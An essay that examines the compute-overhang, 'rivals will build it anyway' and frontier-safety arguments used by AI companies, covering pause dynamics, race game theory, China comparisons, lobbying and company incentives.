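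Even a large jump isn't necessarily harmful. Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on how far developers advance, not how fast. On this view, a quick catch-up adds nothing to the second danger and shortens exposure to the first. It does harm if researchers reach the 16-unit model knowing less about safety than they would have known without the ban. Since they have the same two years either way, that depends on whether they would have learned much more from a year with the 4-unit model than from another year with the old one.

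### From Bostrom's overhang to OpenAI's

Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom describe a different danger in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). In their scenario, computing power keeps doubling while the software for human-like intelligence proves very hard to write, so hardware is cheap and plentiful by the time someone succeeds. Copies of the program could soon outnumber people, and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term the same way and describes the alternative, in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so powerful AI remains rare for a while.

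Bostrom's overhang can form without a pause. Chips accumulate before somebody discovers the right software, and the danger comes from then running many copies of it. In the later version, developers have the chips but aren't permitted to use them for a larger training run, and the danger comes from training a much larger model once they are. Evidence for one kind of overhang is not automatically evidence for the other. For example, the later kind could still build up after the right software has been found.

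The best-known use of the argument is in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which Altman published for OpenAI in February 2023. He describes a two-by-two matrix of short or long timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, and slow or fast takeoff. He writes that many at OpenAI think "the safest quadrant" is "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds." Short timelines, he argues, seem to make coordination easier and are more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang." A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem and adapt.

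Altman's version is one sentence long and does not define compute overhang. Hadshar and Lintz, researchers who did not work at OpenAI and had no contact with its leaders, reconstructed the case in 2023 as charitably as they could. Their case rests on the claim that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, though they concede that a slow takeoff after long timelines would be even safer if it could be achieved. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all Western and most openly worried about AI's risks, so an agreement among them looked easier than it might later. The available chips were also closer to fully used than they might be after a breakthrough in chip design, a surge of investment or a moratorium on large training runs.

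The argument also depends on the premise that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. During takeoff, researchers could test safety methods on very powerful systems, governments could respond to dangers they had seen, and people could get used to each generation of models before the next. If a one-year pause now shortened takeoff by six months, the pause would be worthwhile unless a month during takeoff was worth more than twice as much as a month before it. Nobody has measured this ratio. Someone who expects most useful safety research to need near-AGI systems might put it at ten, while someone who thinks governments need years to negotiate a treaty might put it below one.

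Hadshar and Lintz found the case stronger than they had expected, but neither was fully convinced. One difficulty is that a company has more control over timelines than over takeoff speed. If takeoff depends mainly on the technology, a developer that hurries loses time early on without gaining any later.

### Overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually led to jumps, the history of technology should contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. The researchers looked for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and the better input then made progress unusually fast. They found no good example.

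Land speed records came closest to showing an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other uses, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them. Jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years, though not quite to the prewar trend, and then progress paused again. Fiber-optic cables look more like a textbook overhang on a graph, but their pause came from within the technology, because the next generation required three technical changes at once. Prohibition was a legal ban that the United States completely reversed. AI Impacts could not find comparable data on the cost of alcohol before and after the ban, but Americans drank less afterward than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

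AI Impacts offers several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. American scientists, for example, suspended all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the moratorium the next year. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not come back when it ends. And it reduces demand for inputs such as chips. If AI companies couldn't train new models, chipmakers would lose important customers and have less reason to develop better chips.

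A search like this can show that overhangs are uncommon, but AI may be an unusual case. In a comment published by AI Impacts, a reader points out that the bottleneck for most technologies is research into the technology, whereas for AI it may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considered warships between the world wars. Something similar to an overhang may have occurred in the US Navy then, though not in the navies of the other great powers.

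In the land speed case, racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved whether or not anyone was breaking records. AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so a ban on all AI activity would probably hurt chip development badly. A ban on large training runs alone would still leave demand for chips from people who pay to use existing models. AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is plausible and worth considering but should not be the default expectation. That conclusion seems right for a ban on all AI activity but too dismissive for a ban only on large training runs.

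### What OpenAI did after 2023

Altman recommended what OpenAI was already doing, building more capable models as fast as it could. The risk of an overhang doesn't by itself favor that course over others. Someone who fears an overhang could also ask governments to lift limits gradually after a pause, or to slow the production of chips.

The idea of an overhang is older than OpenAI, which was founded in December 2015, so Altman did not invent the worry to suit his company. But he used it to argue for short timelines about three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. To show that the belief led to the strategy, an auditor would need an earlier document in which OpenAI's leaders compared moving fast with the alternatives.

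In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise close to that much, but calculated that even 1 percent of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment. Altman now wanted to end the scarcity of computing power that he had treated as a safeguard a year earlier. Lovely invited him to explain if he had changed his mind.

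Scott Alexander explains the conflict in Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*. If developers always build the most capable AI that existing chips allow, AI can then improve only about as fast as the chip supply, which normally grows slowly. This protection disappears if those developers also expand the chip supply as quickly as they can. Alexander concludes that OpenAI is sincerely interested in safety, but only where it is compatible with scaling up as fast as possible.

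Altman has a limited defense that his critics don't acknowledge. An overhang consists of computing power that developers are not using for their largest runs, so a company that puts each new chip straight into training adds nothing to it. The chip plan is therefore consistent with the claim that a pause would be dangerous, but it conflicts with the claim that haste leads to a slow takeoff, which depended on chips remaining scarce. The plan would also have made any later pause riskier by Altman's own reasoning. If the chip supply grew tenfold a year instead of fourfold, a two-year ban could lead to a 100-fold jump instead of a 16-fold one.

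Others defended Altman on different grounds in the EA Forum discussion of *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. One commenter argued that his conduct can be explained without bias or a dark motive. He may simply think that faster AI is good, which is a reasonable view for someone who cares mostly about people alive today and expects them to benefit. Another suggested that he wants OpenAI to be far ahead at the decisive moment so that it can be careful then. Both explanations are possible, and neither involves bad faith. But on either account, Altman would have wanted to move fast whether or not a compute overhang was dangerous, so his published argument did not determine his position. This is the pattern Lewis describes, where the recommendation stays the same while the reasons for it change.

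The reported 2024 talks were not commitments, but OpenAI later made large ones. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI's hunger for computing power has Sam Altman dashing around the globe* reports that the company told investors in 2025 that it would spend about $16 billion that year on renting servers, and that the figure could reach about $400 billion in 2029. Blue Spoon Consulting's *What Hath Sam Wrought?* cites a press report that Altman told employees of a goal of 250 gigawatts of capacity by 2033, which would cost more than $10 trillion. OpenAI may scale back these plans, but they are consistent with the 2024 talks, so those talks were not a brief departure from a policy of working within existing supply.

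Hadshar and Lintz, who had no stake in OpenAI, defended the overhang argument without fully accepting it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds a related effect in a model of an international pause. Even if every party complies, growing computing power shortens the time a rival would need to catch up with the leader, from 12 months when the pause begins to less than 6 after two years. This supports the idea that a pause becomes more fragile with time, though inspectors could offset the effect by detecting cheating faster. Amodei, who does share OpenAI's interest, opposes a pause mostly for other reasons. In the passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he mentions authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and the prospect of building it safely, but not an overhang.

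If Altman's argument were correct, OpenAI should avoid speeding up the supply of chips and should support limits on how fast training runs grow, both of which would go against its interests. Altman accepted the second in principle. The same 2023 essay from OpenAI suggests that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models." The company deserves credit for writing this. OpenAI could not have brought about such an agreement alone, but it could have refrained from seeking trillions of dollars for chips. Given this record, a reader should give very little weight to the belief of OpenAI's leaders in the overhang argument, though the argument's arithmetic does not depend on that belief.

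### The capability overhang

In January 2026 OpenAI began a public campaign about the capability overhang, and OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) urges everyone to focus on managing it. This overhang consists of AI abilities that customers don't use, not spare chips, and the remedy is wider adoption of AI products, which OpenAI sells.

The main evidence is in OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). OpenAI counted how much text its models generate while reasoning toward an answer, and compared users on the same paid ChatGPT plan. A power user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much. Across more than 70 countries, users in leading countries used three times as much per person as users in lagging ones.

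These figures show that usage is uneven, as it is for most products. The heaviest readers at a library also borrow several times as many books as the typical member, but that doesn't mean the typical member is missing out. A retired person who asks ChatGPT for recipes may already get everything they want from it. OpenAI acknowledges that the measure is an imperfect proxy, and also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs suit AI would both use it more and save more time, so the survey doesn't show that others would gain as much by copying them.

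The claim is probably still partly right. New technologies often take years to spread through an economy, and 19 percent of active users on OpenAI's enterprise plan had never tried its data analysis tool. The argument is weaker where it moves from that observation to the proposed solution. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026), the head of OpenAI for Countries, recommends the partnerships that his division offers to governments. The report's initiatives for education, health, job skills, cybersecurity, disaster response and startups are also OpenAI programs. A finance minister would learn little from the report about whether a cheaper product, a rival's model or better general education would do more for productivity.

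OpenAI's financial interest here is mixed, because subscribers on a flat monthly fee cost the company more when they use more reasoning. Added revenue would come from new subscribers and from contracts with companies and governments, which is consistent with a campaign aimed at national leaders.

Slower progress at the frontier would also narrow the gap, since users would have time to catch up. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that this would suit the leading AI companies. He believes that the recent calls to pace development are sincerely about safety, but points out that a slowdown would also relieve problems that rapid improvement has created for the companies. If he is right, a company can cite the overhang either to sell more of its current models or to justify a delay that protects its lead. Since both responses serve the company's interest, a reader has to compare their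 effects to judge which is better.

### The 2026 shortage of computing power

In his 2023 argument, Altman assumed that developers could prevent an overhang by using chips as they became available. By 2026, developers were using nearly all the available chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022 and doubles every seven months, yet demand has grown faster. AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on one request, account for much of the increase in demand. Rental prices for four-year-old chips have risen when they would normally fall. OpenAI's early data center deals, which looked reckless to many observers, may now be a commercial advantage.

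A shortage weakens the overhang argument only for very short pauses, which would build up little because no chips are sitting idle. During a longer pause, new chips would keep arriving, and if computing power doubled every seven months, developers would have about 11 times as much after two years. The shortage also removes one of the reasons AI Impacts gave for doubting overhangs. If chipmakers lost all their orders for large training runs, they would still have customers waiting for chips to run existing models, so a ban on training alone would probably not slow chip production much.

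Chips can also form an overhang while in use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that AI companies may spend on making their models more capable. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64 to 19 percent but keeps every chip busy, using most of the freed computing power to serve customers. If the rule ended overnight, the company could more than triple its capability research by reassigning chips. If its total computing power had first grown fourfold over a year, the increase could be more than thirteenfold. The company might reassign only some of the chips, because it would have to turn away customers, who pay well during a shortage. Regulators could reduce the risk further by raising the permitted share in steps.

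The shortage may also make later pauses less risky than earlier ones. AI grew so fast after 2022 partly because factories could switch from other chips to AI chips. Second Thoughts reports a forecast that AI will take a majority of the world's memory chip production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027, and expects AI to use most of the capacity for making advanced chips by 2030. Once there is little left to divert, growth has to come from new factories, which take years to build. If growth in computing power fell to twofold a year, a two-year ban would allow a fourfold jump instead of a 16-fold one. Altman assumed that the overhang gets worse the longer AGI takes. That could prove wrong for the chip supply, though cheaper chips and better algorithms would still add to the overhang over time.

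Developers have in effect followed the strategy Altman recommended in 2023 by using computing power almost as fast as the industry could supply it. Progress still accelerated, starting in about the summer of 2026 by Amodei's dating. It might have been even more sudden if more chips had been idle, though this can't be tested. But Altman's case for short timelines relied on the hope that a shortage of chips would keep progress slow, and the shortage has not done so.

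## The argument that rivals will build it anyway

The claim that rivals will build AI anyway has two versions, one about other American companies and one about China, and they support different policies. If Google would keep building AI after OpenAI stopped, OpenAI has little reason to stop alone, but Congress could pass a law that binds both companies. A company arguing against that law needs the claim about China, because Congress cannot regulate Chinese developers.

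There is good evidence that rival companies would build the technology anyway. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson recall that Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. The leading companies now change places on performance rankings every month. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that races between companies also emerged in simulation games, especially when governments left companies alone and ignored the risks. A company's promise to stop on its own is therefore hard to keep, and Anthropic has removed its pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

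### Two games that both look like a race

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoff in two versions of this game. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

| This developer | The rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
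| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is a developer's best choice whatever the rival does. A developer that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from both holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each developer gains by breaking the promise.

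In the stag hunt, racing alone earns only 2, perhaps because a developer in a hurry may lose control of what it builds. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back, though racing is still the best reply to one that races. With these numbers, a developer should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, so an agreement that inspectors could verify might be enough to get both to hold back.

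The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma come from *Against racing to AGI*, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use them to present the case for racing before attacking it. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a leader might not be able to dominate a rival who can steal its models or sabotage its data centers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their revised numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back. Both yield 3 against a restrained rival, and against a racing rival, racing yields 1 while holding back yields 0. Restraint becomes the better reply to a restrained rival only if the payoff for racing alone is below 3, as in the stag hunt above.

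What decides between the two games is mostly how dangerous the technology is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, compares racing alone with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Let q be the probability that the winner loses control of its AI, W the benefit of winning with an AI that stays under control, and D the harm of a disaster. Racing alone is better than mutual restraint only if

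(1 − q) × W > q × D

which means that q must be below W ÷ (W + D). If a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 50 percent. If a disaster would be nine times as bad, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk exceeds 10 percent.

The harm of losing to a rival does not appear in this condition, but it affects how much a side must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent, disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and both sides have an equal chance of winning. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is more than 44 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is four times as bad, it must be more than 67 percent sure.

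According to the essay, Amodei has put the risk from AI at 10 percent or more. If he means the risk of losing control, he can consistently call the race a prisoner's dilemma only if he thinks losing control would be less than about nine times as bad as winning would be good. A commenter on the essay noted that an individual decision-maker might value winning more than a country would, because advanced AI could save that person from aging and death. An executive who hopes for this, or who owns shares in the company, could see a prisoner's dilemma where the public faces a stag hunt.

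*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models a leading state and a lagging one, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. The temptation to sprint is strongest when they are nearly level. The leader may also prefer to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races. Opponents of a pause worry about this case, and trust alone would not solve it. The paper's main conclusion is that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. This is convenient for two of its seven authors, who work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But the paper concedes that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited.

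The fact that people are moving fast doesn't show that their situation rewards speed. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are certainly playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake. Grace also describes cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. In an essay for TIME, Grace writes that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

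This doesn't show that speed is a mistake. Well-informed people who invest heavily in going fast probably expect to gain from it, and AI companies do gain customers by being ahead. But a company's gains from speed may not extend to its country, and "we are in a race" is often an argument about the country's interests.

### How competition reduces safety

Developers also choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0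 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The reduction also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs ε ÷ n. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain equals the cost:

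s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

Where this formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. The table applies the model with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In the model, reducing enmity makes everyone safer, while adding teams increases the danger. Information about where teams stand also increases it, because a team that knows its lead is narrow can take few precautions without being overtaken. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of μ and e, and the model assumes that the first AI decides everything.

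The model also assumes that every team competes, so it can't show that competing is wise. A company that joins because others are already racing adds a team. This raises the risk unless the company is more careful than the other teams, as advocates of a safety-minded leader hope it will be.

### The China argument in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

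In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the U.S. Congress after Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million users. According to the hearing record, Senator Orrin Hatch warned against overregulation and asked which new laws would help. Zuckerberg suggested simpler explanations of how companies use data and more control for users. He then said that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American firms had to be able to innovate or "we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors." Transformer presents the remark as an argument against restricting innovation and omits the consent requirement. Zuckerberg was using China to argue for lighter rules rather than none.

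Defense contractors used the argument to seek government spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In January 2025 Wang told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war."

By then AI companies and their investors were also using the argument against specific laws. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive has argued that differing state laws would help China. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman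 and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." When Senator Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI regulation, the head of the American Edge Project accused lawmakers like him of "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

Politicians have also adopted the theme of national rivalry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between nations and that several senators then took up the link between unrestricted AI development and American values. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that both parties prioritize beating China, though Democrats more often say that well-designed rules can help innovation.

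This history shows that many of the people who repeat the claim about China wanted contracts or lighter rules. Their agreement therefore adds less evidence than their number suggests, though the claim may still be true. Transformer also has interests. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, and Transformer's criticism falls more heavily on Anthropic's competitors. Readers can check most of the statements Transformer quotes, but it chose which ones to include.

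Even if the race is real, that alone is not enough to reject a safety law. Someone who cites China against both a safety law and a two-year halt has to estimate how long each would delay American developers. If mandatory testing slowed them by, say, 5 percent, they would lose about 18 days a year. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A two-year halt would be longer than that entire lead, while the testing law would use up a small part of it, though several such laws could use up much more.

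Arbel and Tokson want policymakers to make this kind of comparison. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but deny that it justifies abandoning the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs, cars and power plants. They argue that military and economic competition in AI has no finish line, and that followers copy whatever leaders discover. The main threat to their argument is AI that improves itself, since a small lead could then compound. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. If they are wrong, being first could matter a great deal, but an AI that improved itself so quickly would also be harder to control.

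### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia conclude

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all say that the United States must stay ahead in AI, and each draws a conclusion that fits its business.

In 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one supporting each proposal. OpenAI asked for faster construction of data centers, more use of AI by the government and looser copyright limits on training data. These measures would give OpenAI more computing power, a large customer and cheaper training material. The link between data centers and national competition is fairly direct. The copyright proposal also has some logic if Chinese developers train on whatever they like, but the government could address the same concern by paying authors for their work.

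Anthropic's main conclusion is that the United States should keep advanced chips from China. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an "entente strategy," in which a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while denying rivals key chips. Export controls cost Anthropic little, because it buys chips and doesn't sell them, and they hold back Chinese developers whose models compete with Claude. Anthropic's business is also to develop AI quickly, as the strategy calls for. However, Amodei doesn't use China as an argument against regulating AI companies. In 2026 he called for a slowdown, with limits that would bind Anthropic too, though they might also preserve its lead.

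Nvidia draws the opposite conclusion about chips. It has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world." David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Nvidia would profit directly from more sales, but readers can investigate the mechanism described in the argument. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) partly supports this argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek built two of its best-known models with H800 chips, which Nvidia had developed to comply with the controls, and Chinese developers responded to the restrictions by making their software more efficient. This shows that they adapted, but not that they would have made less progress with unlimited chips.

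Anthropic and Nvidia cannot both be right about exports. Someone who knew only what each company buys and sells could have predicted both positions, so each company's position is weak evidence about who is right. Their disagreement is more useful, because each has a reason to find the flaws in the other's case.

### How close China is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary partly because some measure time and others measure scores. Epoch AI's average is seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a gap of up to nine months, as Chinese developers contend with export controls and a crackdown on copying.

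The gap in scores looks much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, who put it at 10 to 15 percent on average over the previous year, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent. China Daily is a state-run newspaper and CAISI is part of the US government, so each has a reason to welcome its own figure. But the figures don't necessarily conflict, because when the best models approach the maximum score on a test, the gap in scores shrinks even if the followers remain just as many months behind.

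The answer also depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, performed significantly worse on hacking tasks than the newest frontier models. In *As the world debates the risks of AI*, Chan and Castillo (2026) quote Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who calls the American lead "narrow and fragile." Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has dozens of strong developers, compared with three American leaders. If one Chinese company gave up, others could take its place.

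This is good evidence that China will keep building powerful AI, but weaker evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that the government is pursuing longer-term development goals instead. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power. A secret program could explain the omission from the strategy, but the computing power would be harder to hide. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

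Several critics of the race narrative rely on the same expert, so their findings are not independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write the research behind Transformer's article. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite him for the view that China isn't racing, as does *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Anthropic would benefit from tougher measures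 against these competitors. But it can see its own account records, so its figures deserve more weight than its opinions about Chinese strategy.

Distillation may be evidence against the claim that the race is real and America must move faster, though people usually cite it in support. If Chinese developers keep up by copying American models, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy, and they would slow down too. Someone who says that China depends on copying cannot also say that it would reach the same level just as soon by itself.

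How much this matters depends on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Developers also learn from each other in ways that are hard to prevent. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that uses more computation to reason before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later.

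A pause would probably slow China without stopping it. Chinese developers could first catch up with the existing frontier, then advance more slowly because they would have to make the discoveries themselves. Anyone who says China will build it "anyway" should estimate how much later, because a two-month delay would leave little time for safety work, while a delay of several years could be worth having.

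### Whether talk of a race creates one

If one country's leaders believe a rival is racing, they have a reason to race too. Arbel and Tokson compare this with the security dilemma in international relations, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Talk of a race would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would race anyway, but in a stag hunt it could destroy the trust that makes restraint possible.

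A laboratory experiment offers some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a game with at least five rounds. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that personal attitudes to risk would matter.

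In further analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds a little under twice as high. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was less stable and missed statistical significance in one of the two fullest analyses. These findings are exploratory and come from a game with small stakes, so they are only suggestive about governments, but they fit the idea that people respond to what they believe a rival is doing.

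The direct evidence about China is anecdotal. Sacks told Transformer that at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, shortly after the White House published its AI plan, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That line says the United States is in a race for global dominance. The participant's claim is plausible, and the American debate works the same way, since opponents of guardrails cite Chinese plans. But nobody has shown that American rhetoric made Chinese developers go faster, and they have commercial reasons to hurry anyway.

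### Applying the five questions

The claim that China will build it anyway supports what all three companies already do. It lets them keep building and selling while they ask for help in the form of data centers, export controls or permission to export.

Whether the belief or the conduct comes first varies from person to person. Altman was warning of a Chinese project by 2017, before ChatGPT existed, but he was also asking for government money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential essay in 2024 that called for a trillion-dollar program to beat China. Shortly afterward he launched a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers and now manages over $1.5 billion. The fund can't explain why he wrote the essay unless he was already planning to start it, but it gives him a reason not to change his mind.

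Zuckerberg's stance on China is the clearest example of a position changing with the arguer's interests. In 2016 he jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer describes as a stunt to court the Chinese government. Two years later, when Congress was considering regulation, he cited Chinese companies as a reason for restraint. China had published its AI plan in the meantime, so new evidence might explain part of the change. The US government has also used the same goal to justify different policies. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to win the AI race, and its successor has favored spreading American technology as widely as possible to win it.

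Some people who don't share the AI companies' interest accept part of the claim. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose AI Futures Project advocates a slowdown, wrote a scenario in which the United States and China race to build AGI. That prediction is inconvenient for them, because a race makes a slowdown harder to achieve. It supports the premise that a race is likely, but they don't recommend racing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, did recommend racing in 2024, with a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The commission doesn't sell AI, but it was set up to study rivalry with China and may be inclined to see rivalry.

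Companies have mostly neglected the implications that would be expensive for them. If China can win by stealing American models, developers should spend heavily on security even when it delays their products. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 would stop the most capable governments. Meta published its Llama models for anyone to download, and DeepSeek built versions of its R1 model on them. Open release is hard to reconcile with advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge, though Meta may have had good reasons for it. Even a reader who accepts that China will remain a strong competitor can give little weight to a company's claim that this rules out a particular safety law, unless the company says how long the law would delay its work and how much sooner China would gain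 from it.

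## The argument that safety requires being at the frontier

Anthropic uses the frontier claim to explain why people who fear AI would build it. In March 2023, when it had just begun to sell Claude, the company published *Core views on AI safety*, which gives the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason the company exists.

### The case from March 2023

In principle, Anthropic conceded, researchers might learn what they need from small models. It offered four reasons why this doesn't work in practice:

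- The most serious dangers may arise only in systems close to human level, and researchers can make little progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides in front of a judge.
- The models that worry Anthropic most don't exist yet, so researchers have to learn how safety methods change as models grow.
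- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from work with large models.

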